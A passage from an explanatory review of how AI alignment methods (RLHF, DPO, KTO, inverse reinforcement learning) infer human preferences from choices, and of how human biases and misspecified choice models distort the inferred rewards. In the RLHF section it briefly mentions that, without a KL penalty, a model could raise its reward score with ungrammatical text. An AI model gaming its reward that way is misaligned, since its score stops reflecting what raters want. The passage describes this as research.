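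AI researchers mainly want a machine that can do the task. A reward function can be good enough for that even if it doesn't separate what drivers want from how traffic behaves in their city. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car trained on such a function might fail in the countryside. Success in the city would not rule out this failure, because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

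### How RLHF uses it

RLHF applies the Bradley-Terry model to raters' comparisons of a language model's answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the usual procedure. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, by minimising the average of

−log P(preferred answer beats the other)

where P comes from the two-option formula with β set to 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. When three-quarters of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is smallest if A scores about 1.1 more, which is the same number we got for the commuter.

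Next, developers train the language model to maximise

average r − w × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. Without this penalty, the model could raise its score by producing ungrammatical text. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty.

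The solution to this problem also has the Boltzmann form. The ideal trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(r / w). Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often and A scores 1.1 more. If w is 1, the trained model gives A three times as often as B, which matches how often the raters preferred A. If w is 0.1, it gives A about 59,000 times as often. Training can therefore produce a model that almost never gives an answer that raters preferred a quarter of the time.

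Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative from 2023, does not train a separate reward model. It expresses the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and trains the model directly on the comparisons. DPO still makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

### What the formula assumes

The reward model in RLHF assigns each response a single utility, which does not depend on how the question is put or who answers it. RLHF usually pools many raters' judgements, so two responses get the same score when the raters split evenly between them. The scores are the same whether the raters are all indifferent, are unable to rank the responses, or are divided, with half strongly preferring one response and half the other.

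A single scale also means that two comparisons can determine a third. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, they must prefer A to C 90% of the time, because the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. A group with circular preferences cannot fit this pattern.

The formula also implies that people make fewer errors when more is at stake. With β at 1, a person picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if the utility gap is 1, 12% if it is 2, and 0.7% if it is 5. When the formula is used to infer utilities from choices, more consistent choices therefore imply a larger gap. Someone who buys cigarettes on 99 days out of 100 gets a gap of 4.6, compared with 1.1 for someone who buys them on 75. If every rater prefers the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting gap grows without limit, even if none of them cares much about spelling. A mistake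 that people make every time would also be interpreted as a strong preference.

Finally, under the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues connect this property to an axiom proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose the smoker chooses equally often between cigarettes and nicotine gum, and the shop adds a second, nearly identical brand of gum. The formula predicts that each product will get a third of the choices, so the cigarettes' share should fall from 50% to 33%. The two brands of gum seem much more likely to share the original 50%. Erna's apple breaks the same rule for a different reason. Comparing answers in pairs keeps this problem out of the data, because each rater sees only two options, but it doesn't show that raters would choose the same way from a longer list.

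### Why researchers keep using it

Analysts can use the formula with imperfect data, because one odd journey makes a reward function less likely but doesn't rule it out. Fitting the reward function is also straightforward. A program estimates how much each feature of a route matters, predicts the routes people would take, and compares them with the real ones. If people spend more time on coast roads than predicted, the program raises the reward for coast roads and repeats the process. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the maximum causal entropy method has a single best solution, so the program can't get stuck on an inferior one.

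It also predicts well in some large applications. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward function with 360 million parameters, which Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application in 2026. The best route under this function exactly matched the driver's route on 50% of car trips, compared with 43% for a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. This was a relative gain of 15.9%. The gain was 24.1% for mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested in fewer cities.

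The choice of inverse reinforcement learning method made little difference, since the paper's method beat the next-best version by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. Giving each road segment its own parameter mattered much more. In the test cities, the baseline matched 42.7% of car trips, a reward function built from a few general features matched 45.5%, and one with a parameter for each segment matched 49.3%.

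Some of those parameters don't represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, though the gate was never closed. The program gave that segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the error. This improved the route suggestions, but travellers had no particular preference for the gate. The researchers acknowledge that the function will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences. The trips also came from people using navigation, and many of them were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested.

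Some evidence suggests that these models can also predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite studies in which economists fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment would change people's behaviour. This is a harder test than predicting more of the same choices, and it supports the economists' use of the formula. RLHF goes further by training a machine to maximise the fitted function. An error that barely affects predictions of ordinary choices may matter more when a machine is searching for whatever scores highest.

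### How common the assumptions are

The review by Smart and colleagues gives some idea of how common this approach is in alignment research. Most of the 94 papers reviewed left values undefined and used preferences in their place. Smart and colleagues judged that 90% treated values as measurable and 53% as static. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87% of the papers, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values an AI system should follow.

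Smart and colleagues drew the 94 papers from a pool of 576, published from 2016 to 2024, that cited the four starting papers, each of which had more than 1,000 citations. They sorted the pool by citation count and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. RLHF is prominent in the four starting papers and is designed to maximise a score, so the way the sample was chosen partly explains the 87%. Smart and colleagues call the figure unsurprising.

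Two of the co-authors coded each paper, and their agreement varied widely by question. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable and 86% on whether it based values on preferences or principles, but only 51% on whether values were static or changing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13 for the static-or-changing question and 0.22 for whether a paper defined value. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70%. The finding that most papers rely on measurable preferences therefore looks fairly solid, but we can conclude very little from the 53% for static values.

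Some developers have acknowledged this limitation. In one of the four starting papers, OpenAI researchers wrote that training their model to follow instructions aligned it with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

### Where prospect theory has entered training

Prospect theory has had little influence on machine learning, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that most earlier work using it was in research on robots that interact with people. In 2024, they applied it to language models with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers, which are more expensive to collect.

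KTO measures gains and losses by the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving an answer and the reference model's, whereas prospect theory measures them in money. KTO's reference point is an estimate of how far the trained model's answers in general have shifted from the reference model's. It values answers on an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, and training pushes good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it.

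Ethayarajh and colleagues kept little of the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. They replaced the power curve, which had an exponent of 0.88, with a logistic curve because the power curve made training numerically unstable. They left out decision weights because people don't see the probabilities of a language model's possible answers. They kept a setting for loss aversion, but by default it is off, and good and bad answers count equally.

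On models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained with DPO solved 40.0%. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered its score to 49.5%. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

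It is less clear that KTO works because it captures how people value things. Giving bad answers twice the weight of good ones, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, lowered the mathematics score to 47.0% and the reasoning score to 30.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers equal or slightly greater total weight, whereas loss aversion would give bad answers more. They suggest that bad answers might deserve more weight when the aim is to prevent toxic output. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve loss aversion. Because the curve flattens at both ends, KTO largely ignores examples that conflict sharply with what the model has learned, many of which may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

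KTO takes each label of good or bad as given and uses a curve from prospect theory to set how much the model learns from it. Bleichrodt and colleagues wanted to use prospect theory to correct people's answers for bias, but KTO makes no such correction. If a rater marked an answer as bad because of how the question was framed, KTO would still train the model against that answer.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapted KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) built on it to make reasoning models more factual. But KTO and DPO usually train models on a fixed set of answers, and researchers have increasingly found that models do better when they learn from new answers they generate themselves. In tests reported in *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), models trained on new answers won against a leading model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those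 trained on fixed data.

Liu and colleagues explain this gap with a part of prospect theory that KTO left out, which is that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that training should therefore sample answers according to how likely people perceive them to be. Researchers had introduced clipping, which limits how far a single training step can move the model, only for stability. Liu and colleagues prove that it is a special case of this adjustment. When they added a version of the adjustment to KTO and DPO, the gap disappeared, provided the fixed data were good enough.

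However, nobody measured how people perceive the probabilities of a model's answers. Liu and colleagues assumed that people distort these probabilities in a pattern with the same shape as for monetary gambles. Their adjustment also helped in mathematics, where a program rather than a person checks the answers, by letting them collect fresh answers up to 64 times less often without losing performance. This suggests that the adjustment may work for reasons unrelated to human perception.

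Work that uses behavioural findings to infer what people want is still rare. Rawat and Rust found relatively little research on inferring rewards from people who reason imperfectly, although they point out that people evidently aren't perfect optimisers, since a chess program can beat every human. In one exception, a 2020 study of YouTube comments, William Hoiles and colleagues assumed that attention has a cost and estimated that cost together with what the commenters valued.

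## What happens when systematic biases are treated as random noise?

Random errors do fairly little harm to an estimate of what someone wants, because they fall in every direction and a program can average them out over many choices. A bias, such as the smoker's craving, pushes choices in the same direction each time, so more data won't remove it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that a model could predict the purchases of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit, yet fail to identify what that person values. They proposed building the bias into the model of choice, and illustrated the idea with people walking to lunch.

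### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Alice lives in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same doughnut shop. She takes the shortest path towards the café, which leads past the farther doughnut branch, and goes in when she reaches that branch. No fixed preference makes this walk sensible, because if she had preferred doughnuts she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had preferred the café she would have kept walking. A program that allows only for random error has to treat part of the walk as a random mistake.

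Evans and colleagues explained the walk with hyperbolic discounting. Their agents choose action a in position s with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the utility of the action itself, d is how far in the future it lies, k measures impatience, and α plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann formula. The next position and next action are s′ and a′, so an agent has to predict what it will do next. Alice, a naive agent, predicts a′ using the delay d + 1, as if the doughnuts would still look distant when she reached them. Her neighbour Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she predicts a′ using a delay of 0, which is how she will actually choose when she arrives.

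Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 and the café is worth 25. The nearer doughnut branch is 3 steps away, the farther one 4, and the café 6. From the start, the nearer branch is worth 10 / 4 = 2.5 to Alice and the café 25 / 7 ≈ 3.6, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the farther branch, doughnuts are worth 10 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 25 / 3 ≈ 8.3, so she goes in for doughnuts.

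Beth foresees this, so she expects the direct route to end with doughnuts four steps away, worth only 2. She takes an 8-step route that avoids the shop, because it is worth 25 / 9 ≈ 2.8, which is also more than the nearer branch is worth. Without that route, she would go straight to the nearer branch, unless she valued the café enough to be confident she would walk past the doughnuts.

To explain an observed path, Evans and colleagues considered many possible walkers with different utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise, including naive walkers, sophisticated ones and some who did not discount at all. They treated all of these as equally likely at first, then used Bayes' rule to favour those who would probably have taken that path. Alice's path had two main explanations. Either her choices were very noisy, or she was naive and liked the café better than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist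 them. If the noodle shop was closed, Beth might also have made her detour because she wanted noodles, then settled for the café when she found the shop shut.

Over three lunches, one person ate doughnuts twice and took Beth's long way round to the café once. From these choices, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that allowed only for noise implied a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as an error.

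A probability of 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it depends on the starting assumptions. It rose when Evans and colleagues assumed at the outset that very noisy walkers were less likely. It also refers to utility before discounting, which their model assumes is the true preference. Someone who thinks the pull at the shop door is part of what a person values, as some would say of the smoker on Monday, would reject that assumption.

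### How people explained the same paths

Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judges, since nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary walker. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café, then saw either Alice's path or Beth's and rated four explanations for it. Those who saw Alice's path gave the highest rating to the explanation that she had given in to temptation, and those who saw Beth's to the explanation that she had avoided it.

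A second experiment left out the earlier lunches and let people write their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. Temptation now came up less often than ordinary preferences and false beliefs. One person suggested that Alice hadn't known about the nearer branch. The model's three most likely explanations matched the three that people gave most often.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 59%. But their reported margin of 7 points either way includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin would be about twice as wide if each person gave one answer. The experiment shows that people don't simply count visits, since nearly everyone should then have said doughnuts, but it is weaker evidence that they inferred a preference for the café.

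### When a wrong model of choice gives a wrong reward function

The café example covers one bias in one situation. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how far people can depart from the assumed model of choice before the inferred reward function becomes misleading. They considered a program with unlimited data that looks for a reward function whose predicted behaviour matches what the person does, and asked whether that function could still be wrong because the person doesn't choose as the model assumes.

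Their weaker test of success is that the inferred and true reward functions have the same best policies. (A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation.) A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality passes this test if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, even if the errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. This is reassuring when the person is merely careless. But the result doesn't cover Alice, who at the shop door will usually take the action that is worse by her own undiscounted utilities, or a smoker who would rather quit but buys cigarettes on most days.

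The stronger test requires the two reward functions to rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order. A program that assumes Boltzmann behaviour passes this test only if its sole error is the value of β, which changes the scale of the utilities but not their order. A program that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour fails even the weaker test if that assumption is wrong in any way.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even on the weaker test. For example, suppose a reward function is altered by adding 900 points when someone enters a shop and subtracting 1,000 one step later, when they leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes are worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 on entering, so they never affect behaviour. A program that assumes 0.9 cannot tell the altered function from the original and could return either. If the person's factor is really 0.91,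 the changes are worth 900 − 910 = −10 per visit, and the two functions lead to different behaviour. If the changes were a thousand times larger, the same error would make them worth −10,000 per visit.

A nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a similar ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that it would give one. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can reach about 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. Small mistakes about how actions affect the world can cause an error just as large.

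Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage, with distances approaching 1. Someone who barely prefers A to B might choose A 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.9%, so a slight misreading of their behaviour would reverse the ranking. The example also suggests that the result is less alarming than it sounds, because a person who is nearly indifferent loses little if an assistant gets the order wrong.

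These are worst cases that require reward functions few people would find plausible, such as one with huge bonuses and penalties that almost cancel. A designer could rule out such functions in advance. Skalse and Abate agree that this might remove some of the negative results, but the designer would then have to be sure that the person's real reward function was still allowed.

Correctly assuming hyperbolic discounting doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify the policy that would be best for them. Evans and colleagues could draw a conclusion about the café partly because they allowed only a few restaurants and a limited range of utilities.

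### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first result was as bad as any of these. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they could construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour was almost identical to the assumed model's, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward function exceeded half the largest possible value.

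The construction is artificial. It makes the imaginary person unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the data and leaves everything else alone. A driver of this kind would favour a steering angle of 12.3 degrees without favouring 12.2. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to behave like this, and they prove that under a smoothness condition, called strong log-concavity,

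expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL(person ‖ model)

where c is a positive number that describes how strongly the condition holds, and KL is the same measure of distance between probabilities that appears in RLHF. Under this condition, a better model of the person guarantees a lower ceiling on the error. Roughly, the condition says that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. That sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

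The guarantee can also be very loose. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, they bound the KL term by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |difference in discount factors| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, this comes to about 8.9. By comparison, a person who always takes the same action is only 1.4 away from a model that picks among the four at random. The formula therefore guarantees that the error will shrink as the model improves, but it barely limits how large the error could be now.

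In experiments, however, small errors in the model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found this in simulations of people who underestimated how often they would slip on a grid, short-sighted planners, and novices at Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also recorded 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards an imitation of these players.

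Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured success by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. That distance can be tiny when the functions rank policies in opposite ways, and huge when one is just a multiple of the other. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Both objections seem right in general, but they matter less in these experiments, where only one number was unknown, such as the position of the landing pad. Inferring one number from a player who misjudges gravity is a much narrower task than inferring what a smoker values, so it is not surprising that it tolerates more error.

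### Mistakes as evidence

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that bias can help a program infer what a person values, provided that the program has the right model of the bias. A perfectly rational person may behave in the same way under many different reward functions, so an observer can't tell which one she has. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in the lane whether or not she likes high speed. A short-sighted driver makes the mistake of starting to overtake on the right if she likes speed, but stays in the lane if she doesn't, so the program can infer her preference from what she does.

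Alice's lunch also shows that a mistake can be informative when we know the bias behind it. If a walker who never discounts goes to the café, we learn only that the café is worth more to her than the 10 she gets from doughnuts. If we know that Alice is naive and that k is 1, we can infer from her failed trip that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30 to her. Below 17.5 she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 30 she would have walked past the second. Random errors can be informative too, as when the commuter's occasional mornings on the motorway let an analyst who knew β estimate the value of the view.

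To test this more widely, Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of departure from rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, hyperbolic discounting and a simple form of loss aversion based on prospect theory. They used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's. In 20 randomly generated problems, a program watched each simulated person and tried to identify the right reward function out of 64. For every departure except loss aversion, the program did better at one or more strengths of the bias than it did with a fully rational person. Optimism helped most. At many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, the program did worse, and nothing suggests that real people's biases have the helpful strengths.

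When the program instead treated a systematic bias as noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias was better than assuming noise, even without knowing the bias's exact strength. This matters in practice because estimates of people's discount rates, for example, vary widely.

### Giving less weight to biased ratings

A language model's raters are biased too, and RLHF normally applies the same β to every comparison they make. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave each comparison its own β in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. One of their examples is a well-known question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible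 because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

In their method, another language model reads the question and the rater's chosen answer and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which a comparison starts to lose weight and k sets how abruptly it does so. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D at 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D at 0.9 gets 0.02 and hardly affects training. A rater who answers the Linda question correctly keeps full weight, because D depends on the answer chosen and not just on how tempting the question is.

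Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training on these labels, a model with 7 billion parameters chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary training with a fixed β, it did so only about 1.7% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels favoured that answer. With the adjusted β, it chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time.

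The improvement depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four where it did little better than chance, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's verdicts were inverted, and reversed them.

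The method still treats bias as noise, but assumes that some answers are noisier than others. It discards a suspect rating instead of working out what the rater wanted, so it loses the information that Chan and colleagues hoped to use. It also works best when a question has a right answer. If a rater turned down the $150 bet, the judge would have to decide whether loss aversion is a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and defend doing so only for biases that psychologists have studied for a long time.

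### Limited attention and limited foresight

Some people choose badly because they don't notice something. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may like the thrill or may not have seen the ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who first picks which objects to attend to and then plans as if nothing else were there. The driver tends to pick a small set of objects that leads to a good plan, but also has habits, such as a tendency to overlook ice. The researchers expressed each habit as a number and looked for the numbers that made the observed driving most likely.

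They tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world. The method recovered the tendencies to ignore ice and traffic cones well, but was worse at recovering the tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting parked cars was so large that even drivers with a habit of ignoring them usually paid attention, so their behaviour showed little evidence of the habit.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning has to explain the same driving with rewards. Banerjee and colleagues gave it the true rewards for everything else, let it add a bonus for driving on ice, and allowed for random errors and a different discount rate, but it still fitted poorly. The simulated driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

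The researchers then recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each. The method assumes that the analyst already knows what the drivers want and uses that knowledge to infer their biases, whereas an assistant to the smoker would need to do the reverse.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied real people and also inferred their rewards. Their method assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead and that this number changes with the situation. It trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated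 road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of their actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes not used to train it.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, planning over the whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several distances, with fixed weights within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several distances, with weights that change with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
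| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

More than half of the improvement over the standard method came without letting foresight vary from moment to moment. Direct imitation predicted best, as one might expect, since it only copies behaviour. A better account of how people plan improved the predictions considerably, but the inferred rewards, which bear more directly on people's values, changed little. Rewards inferred with limited foresight had an average correlation of about 0.75 with the standard method's in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task, while separate runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.88.

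Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire responses. People whose foresight varied more reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. Impulsive people changed their foresight more when a vehicle was near, though the evidence was clear only on the highway, where the measure varied a good deal between training runs.

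### People who are still finding out what they like

A person can also choose badly through inexperience. Someone new to a film service may try westerns and comedies for months before discovering that they like thrillers best. If the service treats the whole record as evidence of settled taste, it will keep recommending westerns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer about such a person from their choices alone. They proved theorems but ran no experiments.

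A learner has "no regret" if the average gap between what they get and what the best option would have given them shrinks towards zero. An observer who always predicts that the learner's latest choice is the best option will lose hardly more in total than the learner does, but may never find out anything else about the learner's preferences. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers would leave the same record whether they liked thrillers far more than comedies or exactly as much.

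The other kind of learner keeps making Boltzmann errors while their estimates of each option become more accurate. The observer can recover this learner's whole reward function from how often they pick each option. If a long record contains 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns, and β is 1, thrillers are worth ln(60 / 30) ≈ 0.7 more than comedies and ln(60 / 10) ≈ 1.8 more than westerns. The early experiments distort these figures less as the record grows. As with the commuter, the observer learns about the less-liked options only because the person keeps choosing them.

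This depends on knowing β and on errors following the formula, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept doesn't capture the limits on human reasoning. They also assume that the viewer had the same tastes from the start but had to discover them. A viewer who came to like thrillers by watching them could leave much the same record, and the early westerns would then have been good choices at the time.

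## Can behaviour alone separate what people value from how they err?

Suppose a person eats a slice of cake every evening, and an AI assistant that does the shopping has to decide whether to keep buying cake. At least four explanations predict exactly what the person does.

| Explanation | What the person values | How they choose | What would help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | Cake more than the health it costs | Takes the best option | Buying cake |
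| Present-biased | Health more than cake | Gives tonight extra weight | Keeping cake out of the house |
| Self-defeating | Evenings without cake | Takes the worst option | Keeping cake out of the house |
| No goals | Nothing | Eats cake automatically | Nothing |

Further observations can refute the simplest version of each explanation. If the assistant asked at breakfast what to buy for dessert, the present-biased person would probably say fruit and the cake lover would say cake. Suppose this person orders fruit at breakfast and still goes out for cake in the evening. Present bias would explain that, but the person could also be rational and enjoy ordering fruit in the morning and eating cake at night. That preference seems odd, but it predicts the same behaviour, and we could explain any later observation by attributing a suitable taste to the person in the same way.

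### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is completely general. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation.
- The reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1.
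- The planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person with policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Nor can the observer rule out any planner that can produce π, since each does so for some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be. Kőszegi and Rabin, as we saw, reached a similar conclusion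 about choices and welfare.

An assistant can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. If it always buys cake, and the person scores cake at −1 and no cake at 1, the loss is 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin each day to decide whether to buy cake limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

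### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

A planner that ignores the reward function looks like a cheat. Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this doesn't work here, because some of the worst explanations are also very simple. They give three, which they call degenerate:

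- The planner always produces the observed behaviour, and the reward is 0 for everything. This is the person with no goals.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate score, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This person is perfectly rational and wants only to do what they already do.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate score, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This person is self-defeating.

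To measure simplicity, they use the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof that the degenerate explanations are simple has three steps:

1. Start with the shortest program that produces any planner and reward function fitting the person.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy.
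3. Add a few more instructions to turn the policy into one of the degenerate explanations.

Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most a fixed amount, c, longer than the simplest explanation of any kind.

This proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every rival takes millions of characters. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove the result only for "c-reasonable" languages, in which the added instructions never lengthen a program by more than c. They leave it to intuition how small c should be, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

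Even granting that, the proof shows less than the paper's title suggests. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit in its program. If c were 20 bits, the sensible explanation could be about a million times more probable than the degenerate ones without contradicting the theorem. To show that Occam's razor favours the degenerate explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible one to be much longer than the shortest explanation. They conjecture this and support it with informal arguments.

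One argument is that a sensible account of a person includes a huge amount of detail about their biases. In experiments on anchoring, for example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky studied Allais's choices in 1974, subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

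These arguments seem rather weak. A program that reproduces everything a person would do must already contain the different effects on chocolate and wine. The sensible explanation only has to add which are biases, and nobody knows how many bits that would take. If the brain works by combining something like goals with something like planning, the sensible explanation could even be the shortest. The history of failure is also weak evidence, since physicists have not found a complete theory of the universe, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

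A separate result doesn't need the conjecture. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the person's behaviour, so do their opposites, −p and −R. Given any reward function, −p does what p would do given the negative of that function, so −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R. In a c-reasonable language, the complexity of the opposite pair is also within c of the original's. A program that picks the lowest score need be no longer than one that picks the highest, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to favour the explanation that the person likes cake and pursues it over the explanation that they hate cake and reliably fail to avoid it. Physicists don't have to choose between two theories that differ only by a pair of cancelling minus signs, because both make the same predictions, but an assistant that maximises the person's reward function has to choose between R and −R.

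Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold when the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate explanations, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which a person has no goals on some days and on other days wants only to do whatever they do.

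### Ambiguities that more evidence can remove

Economists and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long known of milder ambiguities. One is the choice of scale, which is harmless for both rewards and utilities. Others matter more, but disappear once we observe the same person in enough different environments.

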